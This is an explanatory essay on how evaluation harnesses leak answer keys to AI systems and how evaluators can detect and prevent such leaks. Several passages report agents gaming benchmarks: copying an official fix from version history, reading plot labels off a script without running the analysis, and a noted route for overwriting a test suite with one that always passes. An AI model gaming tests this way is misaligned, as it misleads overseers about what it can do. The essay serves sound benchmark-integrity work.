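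*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes an agent that solved a programming task by retrieving the official fix from the project's version history. The task's configuration also had a field that identified the correct solution. The harness exposed the answer, so editing the prompt or the grader would not have prevented this.

### A prompt that contained the answer key

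*Fidelity Is Not Enough* (Ye and Lin, 2026) reports a leak in its own benchmark. Ye and Lin tested whether AI agents can find values in datasheets, the documents that list an electronic component's properties. The main benchmark has 25 claims about three sensors, such as one sensor's maximum supply current. The agent searches the datasheet and submits a value, and the scorer looks for required text, usually a number and a unit.

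The code that wrote the prompt copied each claim's entire record into the agent's message, including the claimed value, the source text and its page, the text that the scorer would look for, and the scoring tolerance. Most of the descriptions that curators had written for the claims also contained the answer. For one claim, the stated operating condition had the same numerical value as the answer.

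Ye and Lin found all this in a code review late in development. They would not have found it from the best models' scores. After the fix, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1 still got all 25 claims right in each of three runs, so the answers in the prompt could not have raised their scores.

The leak may have mattered more for a weaker model. During development, a Qwen model passed every claim without opening a datasheet. Ye and Lin attribute the unopened datasheets to a formatting setting that blocked the model's tool calls, but this does not explain why its values were right. It seems most likely that the model took them from the prompt, which still contained the answers at that point. When Ye and Lin later gave a newer Qwen model no documents and no leaked answers, it submitted values for five claims and got none right.

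To fix the leak, they limited the prompt to a list of permitted fields and rewrote the descriptions. They then reran the whole benchmark and reported only model scores from after the fix.

While the leak was open, the researchers had chosen the claims, the required text, the minimum confidence that an agent had to report, and the rules for classifying failures. New runs could not undo those decisions. The researchers point out that a threshold chosen because leaky runs passed it is still contaminated after a rerun.

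They could check some of these decisions. A second person worked out the required text again from the datasheets alone and agreed with the original on 21 of the 25 claims. Of the other four, two had no answer, one used a different unit, and one contained a copying mistake. The same check failed for the confidence thresholds because the instructions were ambiguous. However, the thresholds seem to have hardly mattered, since they decided only one of 74 results in the stored runs. There was no comparable check on the choice of claims.

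Even the guide for this blind check leaked an answer, because its formatting example, "1.7", was the correct number for one of the claims. An earlier version of the guide had leaked four answers.

### What an error message gives away

After a failed attempt, a harness often sends the system an error message. Suppose the answer is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 100, and the label is 42. In the first row below, the system answers "forty-one", and in the other two it answers 41.

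| Message | What it reveals about the label | Labels still possible | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Invalid type" | Nothing, if the task already asks for a number | 100 | 0 bits |
| "Wrong answer" | It isn't 41 | 99 | about 0.01 bits |
| "Expected 42" | Everything | 1 | about 6.6 bits |

One bit is the information needed to halve the number of possibilities.

An "invalid type" error is safe to return to the system only if the harness gets the required type from the task and not from the label. Suppose the labels are numbers, except that questions with no answer are labeled "none". If the system outputs 41 for every question, a checker that compares the output's type with the label's type would return the error only for those labeled "none". The errors would then reveal to the system which questions have no answer.

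The message "wrong answer" reveals little when a question has many possible answers, but on a true-or-false question it reveals the correct label. The information also accumulates over many attempts, as in oracle stopping. The messages "too low" and "too high" reveal far more. A program that can't do the task can use them to find any whole number from 1 to 100 within seven guesses by halving the range each time.

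A test failure message such as "Expected 42" lets the system copy the answer. Programmers routinely see the expected output of a failed test, and showing it to a model is fair if the user would have that test too. *Dr. Boot* (2025) includes the expected output in its feedback on one set of programming tasks but withholds it on another, APPS, because the example tests in APPS overlap with the hidden tests.

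Adnan and Kuhn (2026), in *On the Limits of Execution Traces for Repairing Assertion Failures*, tested repair loops on BigCodeBench tasks, where a failed test shows its input and expected output and the same tests determine the score. A program could therefore pass a test by returning the expected value for that one input. Of 1,014 cases that an ordinary repair loop had failed to solve, repair with a record of the program's variables solved 299, while fresh attempts without feedback solved 227. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of better debugging from the effect of seeing the answers to the grading tests. The ordinary loop had also seen those answers and still failed, so the answers alone were probably not enough.

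On LiveCodeBench, another set of programming tasks, some tests are hidden, and the only feedback from them is that a hidden test failed. Fresh attempts solved 29 of 449 cases and repair solved 22, a difference that could be due to chance. Adnan and Kuhn calculate that if there are 1,000 equally likely corrections, trying one and learning only whether it passed provides, on average, about 0.011 bits of information about which correction is right. This figure does not measure information about the test's expected output.

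Hints can also depend on the answer key without containing the answer. For *SecondChance* (2026), Dokme, Avsian and Heck collected mistakes AI agents had made in tasks such as customer service, and had 12 models continue from just after each mistake. The models got either no help, a notice that there had been a mistake, its location, or guidance on repairing it. The guidance never included values that appear only in the task's reference solution.

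The best model fully recovered in 16% of cases without help and in 27% with guidance. In one group of tasks, the notice and the location made almost no difference, but guidance raised the number of corrected mistakes from 10 to 70 out of 228 runs. Even the notice comes from the evaluator's records, so only the 16% figure measures recovery by an agent working alone.

### Supplying a step that the system should work out itself

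A harness can inflate a score without revealing anything about the current item's label. Mohammadi and Rowlands (2026), in *Are We Measuring Anticipation?*, study systems that watch a video of someone preparing food and predict the next action. Knowing the person's earlier actions helps with this prediction. In real use, a system would have to recognise those actions from the video, but some evaluations supply the true list from the human annotations.

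The earlier actions in the list were the correct answers to earlier predictions in the same video, so the list leaks answers even though it contains nothing from the future. A test would find this leak by changing all the labels, but not by changing only the next action's label, which leaves the list the same.

Mohammadi and Rowlands call the resulting difference in scores a privileged-information gap. To measure it on Breakfast, a set of cooking videos, they trained one model on recognised actions and one on true actions, then tested both models with both kinds of list:

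| Model trained on | Tested with recognised actions | Tested with true actions |
|---|---|---|
| Recognised actions | 30.3% | 44.9% |
| True actions | 23.8% | 62.3% |

The true list adds 14.6 points for the model trained on recognised actions and 38.5 points for the model trained on true actions, probably because the second model has learned to rely on a perfect list. The study's main figure, the 32.0-point gap between 30.3% and 62.3%, compares the two models when each is tested with the kind of list it was trained on. A developer who trained on true lists and reported 62.3% would have a system that scores 23.8% in use.

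How much a list of past actions helps depends heavily on its source. Mohammadi and Rowlands trained models to predict the next action from the list alone, without the current stretch of video. These models scored 32.5% with recognised actions and 59.2% with true ones, a gap of 26.8 points before rounding. The annotations also showed where each action starts and ends, which could also have explained the gap. When the harness requested predictions at fixed intervals and the recogniser worked without those boundaries, the scores were 28.1% and 47.5%. The gap was smaller, at 19.4 points, but still large.

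They recommend testing four conditions side by side. On Breakfast, the results were:

| What the system receives | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Video only | 21.7% |
| Video and recognised actions | 30.3% |
| Video and true actions | 62.3% |
| True actions only | 58.8% |

Adding video to the true list of past actions raises accuracy by only 3.5 points, so a score of 62.3% is mostly evidence that people make breakfast in a predictable order, not that the system understands the video. In a related experiment, giving the model one true past action raised accuracy from 23.8% to 51.0%, while giving it one recognised action raised accuracy only to 27.4%.

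The gap varies widely between datasets. It was 32.0 points on Breakfast, 7.7 on 50 Salads, a set of salad-making videos, and 4.0 on GTEA, another kitchen dataset. It was less than half a point on Assembly101 and EPIC-100, but accuracy on those two was below 20% even with the true list.

The quality of the recogniser explains some of the variation in the gap. In a version of the test without annotated boundaries, the recogniser labelled 44% of short video windows correctly on Breakfast, where the gap was 36.0 points, 75% on 50 Salads, where it was 10.5 points, and 99.6% on GTEA, where it was 8.0 points. Wrong labels can't explain much of the gap on GTEA, so the way the software divides the video into actions may also matter. A better recogniser could shrink the gap on the same dataset.

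Giving a system the true list of earlier steps is fair if its users will have that list too. For example, a machine that reliably logs every step could pass its log to a system that predicts the next step. Mohammadi and Rowlands object only to presenting the score as a measure of how well the system predicts steps from video alone.

### Labels released too early

In forecasting, past labels are often legitimate inputs, because a user will know yesterday's outcome today. But the harness must not release a label before a user could know it. Wang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage Distorts the TGB Node Affinity Leaderboard*, found that the widely used Temporal Graph Benchmark (TGB) releases labels too early. TGB contains networks that change over time, and one of its tasks is to predict how someone will divide their future activity, for instance how much they will listen to each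 genre of music.

Wang and colleagues assign each label a query time, when the system must make its prediction, and an availability time, when all the events that the label summarises have happened. A label may be used as an input to a prediction only if the label's availability time is at or before the prediction's query time.

According to the benchmark's documentation, each label in three of the four datasets summarises the week after the query time. Wang and colleagues compared the labels with the recorded events on the surrounding days and found that each summarises only a single day, about five days later. The harness nevertheless releases each label as soon as it has scored the prediction.

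Suppose the query time is the start of day 10, and the task is to predict a user's activity on day 15. At that point, only activity through day 9 could be known. But the harness has already released the labels for days 10 to 14, so the system has to forecast only one day ahead instead of six.

The fourth dataset, which covers trade between countries, has a different problem. All the trade in a given year has the same timestamp as that year's prediction, and the harness gives the system the trade data before the system makes its prediction. A simple program that adds up the trade gets a perfect score without forecasting anything.

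The corrected protocol gives the system only events from before the query time and withholds each label until its availability time. The questions and labels stay the same. Wang and colleagues apply both rules in training and testing, since a model trained with early labels would learn to depend on them.

They tested NAVIS, the best published method, which can run on either past labels or past events. The table gives its scores on a ranking measure where 1 is perfect:

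| Dataset | Past labels, original | Past labels, corrected | Past events, original | Past events, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music genres | 0.527 | 0.501 | 0.520 | 0.520 |
| Reddit posts | 0.569 | 0.549 | 0.552 | 0.552 |
| Cryptocurrency tokens | 0.513 | 0.439 | 0.444 | 0.444 |
| Trade | 0.863 | 0.863 | 0.998 | 0.863 |

On the first three datasets, NAVIS appeared to work better with past labels, which leaked, but with the corrected protocol it works slightly better with past events. On the trade data, past events were the input that leaked, and their advantage disappears with the corrected protocol.

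The tested methods that use past labels lost 3% to 17% of their scores on the first three datasets. A method that simply repeats the latest label lost the most, 13% to 17%. Rankings changed too. For example, NAVIS with past labels fell from joint first to seventh of eight on the cryptocurrency data. The leak did not change every conclusion, though. A simple weighted combination of averages over past labels and events came first or joint first on every dataset under both protocols.

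Some of the new differences are small, such as 0.003 for NAVIS on the Reddit data. NAVIS is also the only trained model in the comparison, and its settings were tuned under the old protocol, so it might recover a little if retuned. But the corrected protocol releases labels as early as possible. Real users would often get them later, which would lower the scores of label-based methods further.

### Agents that read the grader's output

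Some AI agents write several possible fixes for a software bug and then use output from the evaluator to choose one. This output may be a verdict, a score or a written explanation. Hu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *AuditRepairBench*, study how this affects rankings. Five of their six kinds of evaluator are language models acting as judges, so most of the signals are opinions, not labels. Whether an agent may fairly use a signal depends on where it comes from:

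| Signal used to choose a fix | Depends on the label? | Would a user have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Result of the hidden grading tests | Yes | Usually not |
| Score from a judge that sees the reference answer | Yes | No |
| Score from a judge that sees only the task and the fix | No | Yes, if the product includes the judge |
| Compiler error | No | Yes |

An agent that uses the signals in the first two rows to choose a fix is doing label-aware repair. A judge that is given only the task and the fix doesn't give the agent access to the label. But once the agent has used the judge's score to choose a fix, that score is no longer an independent measure, as with PEARL's repaired graphs.

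In one comparison, Hu and colleagues changed the evaluator and looked at how 60 agents moved in the rankings. For seven agents involved in changes in the top three, they blanked out any evaluator output that the agent was using to choose a fix, but left the final grading alone. This reduced the shift in rank by 3.2 to 4.5 places for four of the agents and by 0.6 to 1.1 places for the other three.

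These results are measured, but the clear divide between the two groups comes partly from how they were defined. Hu and colleagues counted an agent as dependent on the evaluator only if there was a reduction of more than three places.

A shift in rank also doesn't necessarily mean that a score is inflated. In another experiment, the researchers blocked one evaluator signal in each of six agents. The shifts in rank fell from 3.4–5.1 places to 1.1–1.9, while the share of bugs fixed on a standard test fell by less than one percentage point. In these agents, the signals seem to have affected how well a fix suited a particular evaluator more than whether it worked.

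The benchmark's own leaderboard depends on both measurements and estimates from screening models. For each case, the software blocks various signals and records whether the agent then chooses a different fix. The screening models estimate the probability that each intervention blocked the intended signal, and these probabilities serve as weights. In an example from the paper, three of five interventions change the choice, an unweighted share of 60%. Those three have weights of 0.92, 0.88 and 0.70, and the other two have 0.15 and 0.05, so the weighted share is 2.50 / 2.70, or about 93%. This is above the 90% threshold at which the case counts as dependent on the evaluator.

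The change in the agent's choice was observed, but the jump from 60% to 93% comes from the models. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the screening models scored 0.96 at recognising blocked signals in 80 cases built by the benchmark's developers, and 0.83 on 79 cases found by two separate groups who had not seen the screening method.

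## How to build an evaluation that others can check

AuditRepairBench has to estimate how much agents that other people have already built depend on an evaluator. The designer of a new evaluation has an easier job, because they can keep the labels away from everything that runs before the scorer and save evidence that they did so.

### Six steps to a score

1. Write the repair rules using development items, which are questions that won't count towards the final score. Also settle the order of the rules, the maximum number of attempts, any thresholds, the scorer, the version of the labels and how unparseable outputs count.
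2. Run the system on a machine that doesn't have the test labels, and send it only the fields on a list of permitted inputs.
3. Save every raw output, including failed attempts, with the exact request that produced it.
4. Apply the repairs to a copy of the outputs and log which rule changed which item.
5. Freeze the requests, raw outputs, repaired outputs, log and code, and calculate a hash of them.
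6. Only then load the labels, match them to the items and score.

For the broken sweater answer, the log would record the rule "close bracket" and the text before and after, `{"location": "bucket"` and `{"location": "bucket"}`. An auditor can apply that rule to the saved raw output and check that it gives the same result. If the repaired text contained "pantry" instead of "bucket", no rule on the list would reproduce it.

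The second step matters most, because code can't use a label that isn't there. Some frameworks, such as Inspect, keep the label in the same object as the output. With these, an evaluator can leave the label field blank during the run and score the saved outputs in a separate pass.

ContractRL, the system for repairing broken tool calls, follows a similar order. Hu and colleagues specify what happens at each stage and whether the software has the correct call:

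| Stage | What the software does | Has the correct call? |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Reads the broken call and the validator's error report | No |
| Patch | Proposes a small edit and applies it | No |
| Validate | Checks the edited call against the tool's public rules | No |
| Retry | Makes at most one more attempt, keeping the first on record | No |
| Freeze | Hashes the ordered record of edits and attempts | No |
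| Score | Loads the correct call and compares | Yes |

The record is append-only, so the software can add entries but not change old ones. Each failed attempt counts against the limit before the next one starts, so extra attempts can't go uncounted. Hu and colleagues also compared 426 training records with the 64 test cases and found no shared cases, tool names or error patterns.

They also supplied a correct edit for each of the 64 cases in advance, and all 64 repaired calls were valid. They present this perfect score as a test of the validator and the record, not of the model's ability to repair calls.

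### What a hash proves

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string called a digest. SHA-256, the function ContractRL uses, produces a digest usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same digest, and changing one character of the file gives a completely different digest. Nobody has a practical way to construct a second file with the same digest. In ContractRL, the hashed record combines the configuration, the code version, the random seed and the ordered list of edits.

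A digest of the repaired outputs is good evidence of timing only if somebody else holds a dated copy. Suppose an evaluator posts the digest of 1,000 repaired outputs on a public site on Monday and receives the labels on Tuesday. If they change an output from "bucket" to "pantry" on Wednesday, the new file's digest won't match the one posted on Monday. If they had kept the digest only on their own computer, they could have changed the file and replaced the digest with a new one.

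A properly posted digest does not rule out repairs made before the freeze. It is just as valid if the harness had already filled in "pantry" on Monday. An evaluator can also freeze 20 runs, score them all and reveal only the best, which will usually be a lucky one. To prevent this selective reporting, the evaluator has to announce the number of runs in advance and publish every result.

A digest also doesn't show what people knew when they made it. Lu, Zhu and Li (2026), in *When Model Rankings Move Without Model Change*, froze and hashed their analysis plan on 3 October 2026. They point out that this "locks the analysis protocol, not the data", because some of the results they analysed already existed by then. They also logged 147 later amendments, each with a timestamp. The log shows what changed and when, but readers still have to judge whether the results influenced the changes.

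The label file needs a digest as well, or somebody could edit the labels to suit the outputs. If a file contains only a few short answers, an outsider could guess its contents by hashing every possibility and comparing digests. Adding a long random string to the file before hashing it prevents this. Revealing the string later lets others check the digest.

### Planting markers in the label fields

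A frozen record can be complete and still contain leaked answers, so an evaluator also has to test the harness. One test is to replace the labels with unique strings and search for those strings everywhere else.

Grynets and colleagues use this test in their benchmark, where language-model judges look for faults in 494 descriptions of database code. The benchmark's record identifiers had revealed the faults, so the researchers replaced each identifier with a hash of the permitted inputs and stopped sending identifiers to the judges. They now treat every field that isn't a permitted input as a label field. The test puts a different made-up string in each label field, runs the pipeline, and checks that none of the strings appears in the requests, the logs or the models' outputs.

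If a string planted in the severity field of record 212 turns up in a prompt, the tester knows there is a leak and where it starts. The test would also have caught the old identifiers, but only if the tester had planted a string there too. That is a good reason to list the permitted fields and distrust the rest, instead of listing the fields that seem dangerous.

Planted markers catch copied labels but not labels that the harness uses without copying. For example, the harness that reads both the first and last place names in a reply and keeps whichever matches the label would pass this test. When the label is a made-up string, neither name matches, so the harness uses its default and the string never appears. A retry message containing only "wrong answer" would pass for the same reason. The test can also miss a label file that an agent could have opened but didn't.

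### The label-permutation test

To catch labels that the harness uses without copying, the tester changes them and checks that nothing before scoring changes. Grynets and colleagues require the requests and outputs to stay identical to the byte. In pseudocode, a version that also works for models with variable outputs is:

```
real = run_before_scoring(items, labels, seed)   # saves every reply

for altered in altered_label_sets:
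    test = run_before_scoring(items, altered, seed, replay=real.replies)
    if test.requests != real.requests: FAIL
    if test.repaired_outputs != real.repaired_outputs: FAIL

PASS
```

The `replay` setting makes the harness return the saved reply to each request instead of calling the model again. If the altered labels change, add or remove a request, the test fails. If they change only how the harness extracts or selects an answer, the requests stay the same but the repaired outputs differ, so the test also fails.

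The tester has to replay saved replies because most models don't give exactly the same output twice. Grynets and colleagues ran three models at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness, and had each judge the same 247 records three times. The three runs still disagreed on 6 records for GPT-4o, 3 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 2 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Without saved replies, differences like these would look like leaks. The tester also has to hold constant anything else that varies, such as timestamps in the prompt.

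Shuffling the labels once may not be enough, because the arithmetic harness that "corrects" an answer only when it is within one of the label would often pass. Two other sets of labels are worth adding, one in which each label equals the system's first answer and one in which no label can match. A harness with oracle stopping would make one attempt per item with the first set and use all its attempts with the second, so the number of requests would change. For programming tasks, where the hidden tests are the label, the equivalents are tests that accept every program and tests that reject every program.

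Replaying saved replies makes little sense for agents that work on live websites or changing machines. For these agents, the tester can give the harness random labels and count how often the final outputs agree with them. On 1,000 four-option questions, a system without access to the labels should agree with about 25% of them, give or take 2.7 points. If the harness copied the label into 5% of the outputs, agreement would rise to almost 29%. If it copied only 1%, the rise would be 0.75 points, which would take about 13 repeats of the whole test to detect, whereas the replay version would catch a single changed output.

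The permutation test misses copies of the answer that don't change with the label column, such as an old file name or a hint in the question. Grynets and colleagues report a subtle case in one of their 19 quality measures, which concerns inconsistent terminology. The names of the permitted fault categories come from the inconsistent terms themselves, so the list of options hints at the right one. The list stays the same whatever the labels are, so a permutation test would not detect the hint, and neither would a search for planted markers.

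### Running a system that has no skill

A no-skill baseline can reveal that a score is too easy to get, even when no label has leaked. Lyu's random detectors showed this for anomaly detection. One of the two baselines that Grynets and colleagues used reported a fault in every description. It was right 77% of the time because 20 of every 26 descriptions had a fault. Grynets and colleagues therefore report balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on faulty and on clean descriptions. The baseline's balanced accuracy was 0.50.

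The other baseline flagged a description as faulty if it was shorter than a cut-off chosen on development items. It scored 0.88 on the held-out items. The three language models scored 0.81, 0.87 and 0.89, and none was significantly different from the length rule. Many of the faulty descriptions were shorter because the benchmark's creators had made them by deleting information. The models named the right type of fault in 84% to 92% of the faulty descriptions, which a length rule can't do, so that may be the more useful result to report.

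To test the repair rules, an evaluator can take the system's real outputs and assign each one to a different question. The format is still realistic, but the answers are unrelated to the questions, so the score after repair should be close to chance. If it isn't, the repair is probably supplying the answers. This test has to leave out any repair that calls the model again, because the model could then answer the question correctly.

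No-skill baselines miss leaks that help only a capable system, such as extra tries at an open-ended maths problem. A high baseline score also doesn't show whether the cause is a leak or an easy test.

### Blocking the suspected channel

Evaluators who suspect a particular channel can close it and run the system again. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes an example from CVE-Bench, which tests whether AI agents can attack websites. One goal was to make the website contact a forbidden server, but the scorer checked only whether anything had contacted it. The researchers became suspicious when agents kept passing, and they found that an agent could contact the server directly. Blocking that route lowered the agents' success rates by 10%.

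Rerunning an evaluation with a channel closed measures how much that channel contributed to the score, which markers and permutations can't do. This works best with the same items and nothing else changed. Suppose that, on a 1,000-item test, closing a channel turns 30 right answers wrong and 10 wrong answers right. The score falls by 2 points, with a margin of error of about 1.2 points. Some answers would have changed anyway, so the evaluator should also repeat the run with the channel open.

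An unchanged score after blocking a channel doesn't prove that the channel was harmless. A strong model may not need the leaked answers, as in the datasheet benchmark, and a model trained with the leak may rely on it more, as in the video experiments. So the evaluator may need to rerun weaker systems and retrain some of them. There may also be other channels that are still open.

### People who have seen the labels

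None of these tests can reliably detect a repair rule that somebody wrote after reading the test errors, because the finished rule doesn't read any labels.

The person who writes the repair rules can work without access to the test labels, and the code's version history can show that the rules were written before the first scored run. A stronger check is to apply the same rules to a second set of test items that nobody has scored before. If repair adds 6 points on the old items and 2 on the new ones, the rules probably fit the old items too closely, although a gap of that size could be chance if the test sets are small.

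### How existing benchmarks measure up

Zhu and colleagues based the Agentic Benchmark Checklist on problems like these and applied it to ten well-known benchmarks for AI agents. Eight of the ten passed the item requiring that the agent be completely isolated from the correct answers.

The two that failed were SWE-Lancer and KernelBench. SWE-Lancer kept its tests in a password-protected ZIP file, but an agent could list and overwrite the file's contents without the password. It could then get a perfect score by replacing the tests with one that always passes. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, ran the reference solution and then the agent's code in the same process, so the agent's code might have been able to read the correct results from memory.

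Another item is whether the benchmark reports the score of a trivial agent, such as one that does nothing. Only GAIA passed, and only because Zhu and colleagues counted its search-engine results as a trivial agent. The omission matters most for τ-bench, where agents handle customer requests. On its airline tasks, an agent that did nothing scored 38%, while one based on GPT-4o scored 35%. Many of the requests were impossible, such as changing a ticket that can't be changed, and agents got credit for leaving the database unchanged. τ-bench had passed the isolation item, so hiding the answers isn't enough to make a score meaningful.

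The checklist scores come from reading papers and code, which can miss what agents do in practice. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, looked instead at transcripts, the full records of what agents read, wrote and ran. They graded access to the correct answer on a four-point scale:

| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
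| 0 | No evidence of access |
| 1 | Ambiguous signs of access |
| 2 | Clear access that doesn't seem to affect the result |
| 3 | Clear access that affects whether the agent passes |

The scale also covers answers that a model seems to remember from training, which is contamination and not a fault in the harness.

SWE-bench Verified had passed the isolation item in 2025, but in one of the transcripts, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the official fix in the project's version history and copied it, including the explanatory comment. Mohl and colleagues used the Inspect framework's version of the benchmark, so other versions may not have this leak. In CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, one task was to run three scripts and read the labels off the final plot. GPT-5.4 opened the plotting script, where the labels were written out, and never ran the analysis; both this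 transcript and the SWE-bench one got a 3.

Reading transcripts is slow, so Mohl and colleagues had two language models scan 1,081 of them for access to answers, and human reviewers checked 333. GPT-5.4 found about 70% of the clear cases and wrongly flagged 16% of the other transcripts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 42% and wrongly flagged 5%. The real detection rates may be lower, because the reviewers could see the scanners' output while grading.

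They also worked out how many transcripts somebody has to read before concluding that leaks are rare. If 5% of transcripts show a leak and a reviewer notices a share s of those, the chance of finding nothing in n transcripts is

(1 − 0.05s)ⁿ.

If 5% of transcripts show a leak, the chance of finding none falls below 5% after about 75 transcripts for a person who notices 80% of leaks, about 120 for a scanner that notices half, and about 140 for Claude Sonnet, which was measured at 42%. Finding nothing in that many transcripts is reasonable evidence that fewer than 5% show a leak.

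Transcript review is poor at finding leaks that leave no trace. When Mohl and colleagues deliberately gave models the correct solution, the models often attempted the task without using it, and sometimes failed. A clean transcript may therefore come from a leaky benchmark. Transcript review is good at finding leaks that agents have used, while planted markers and permutation tests are better at finding leaks that an agent could use in a later run.

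Lu and colleagues tested how scoring choices affect the ranking of systems that extract relationships between people, places and other things from documents. Most of the systems were retrained copies of published models. The researchers kept the predictions fixed and switched the version of the labels, the threshold or the scoring rule. The order of two systems reversed in 13 of 57 comparisons.

Ten of those 13 reversals came from one choice, between a fixed threshold and each system's own way of setting it. The other three came from switching to a revised version of the labels, so the 13 aren't independent findings. Although the audit doesn't show that anybody chose a threshold to favour a system, it shows that an evaluator who picks the threshold method or label version after scoring can sometimes decide the winner. Both choices therefore belong in the first step of the protocol.

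### Cost, closed models and private test sets

Saving and hashing outputs costs almost nothing. Replaying replies requires no new model calls, and Lu and colleagues' audit of saved predictions runs on an ordinary processor. Blocked-channel reruns, new test items and human review are much more expensive. A single task can use between 100 million and 1 billion tokens (the pieces of text a model processes), according to Mohl and colleagues, so a second run of a large agent benchmark may be too expensive. An evaluator on a small budget could start with the markers, the permutation test and a do-nothing baseline, and rerun only a sample of items if something looks suspicious.

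Outsiders can use a closed model only through the provider's service, so the saved requests are the main evidence. Anyone can use them to confirm that the harness sent no labels, and can check from the saved replies how the evaluator processed the outputs. But outsiders have to take the provider's word for what happened inside the service, which may have retried, searched the web or switched to a newer version of the model. The provider may also have trained the model on the questions.

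A private test set solves some of these problems. An independent organisation keeps the labels, receives frozen outputs and returns a score, so the system's developers can't use the key to repair individual answers. But they could still work out labels from the scores. On a 1,000-item test, a developer could resubmit the same outputs with one answer changed, see whether the score moved by 0.1 percentage points, and repeat this for other items. The organisation should limit submissions, round the scores and publish how many times each developer has submitted.

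Private labels are also harder for outsiders to check. The organisation can post a digest of the label file before the first submission and publish the file once it retires the test. Until then, it could let an independent auditor run the permutation test and review a sample of labels.

### A reporting table for 1,000 items

In this invented example, a model answers 1,000 four-option questions. The harness applies fixed format rules, and then the model reviews each of its answers once. Neither step has access to the labels.

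| Result | Items | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Right without repair (raw score) | 640 | 64.0% |
| Unparseable without repair | 100 | 10.0% |
| Fixed by the format rules | 52 | 5.2% |
| Broken by the format rules | 0 | 0% |
| Fixed by the review | 23 | 2.3% |
| Broken by the review | 31 | 3.1% |
| Unparseable after both repairs | 12 | 1.2% |
| **Right after label-blind repair (main score)** | **684** | **68.4%** |
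| Oracle score, not achievable in use: review only the answers that the labels mark wrong | 715 | 71.5% |
| No-skill baseline: outputs assigned to other questions, format rules only | 247 | 24.7% |

A reader can check the rows because they add up. The format rules raise the number of right answers from 640 to 692. The review then fixes 23 wrong answers and breaks 31 right ones, which leaves 684. The oracle score counts the 23 fixes but not the 31 new errors, so it is 3.1 points too high as a measure of the system.

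The limited number of questions gives the main score a margin of error of about 2.9 points. The 12 unparseable outputs count as wrong, but even if all of them contained the right answer, the score would be only 69.6%. Lu and colleagues treat results as unverifiable if more than 5% of the outputs are invalid, and only one of the 17 language-model settings they tested met that standard. In this example, the raw score would fail it and the repaired score would pass.

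Below the table, the evaluator should state how many complete runs they made, where and when they posted the digests, which version of the labels they used, which leak tests the harness passed, and whether anyone who wrote the repair rules had seen the test labels.

Listing fixed and broken items separately for each repair also shows that the gain came from the format rules. The review broke 8 more items than it fixed, which could be chance, but there is no sign that it helped. If the evaluator dropped the review and reported 69.2%, the test labels would have influenced the choice of procedure, so that score would need confirming on new questions.
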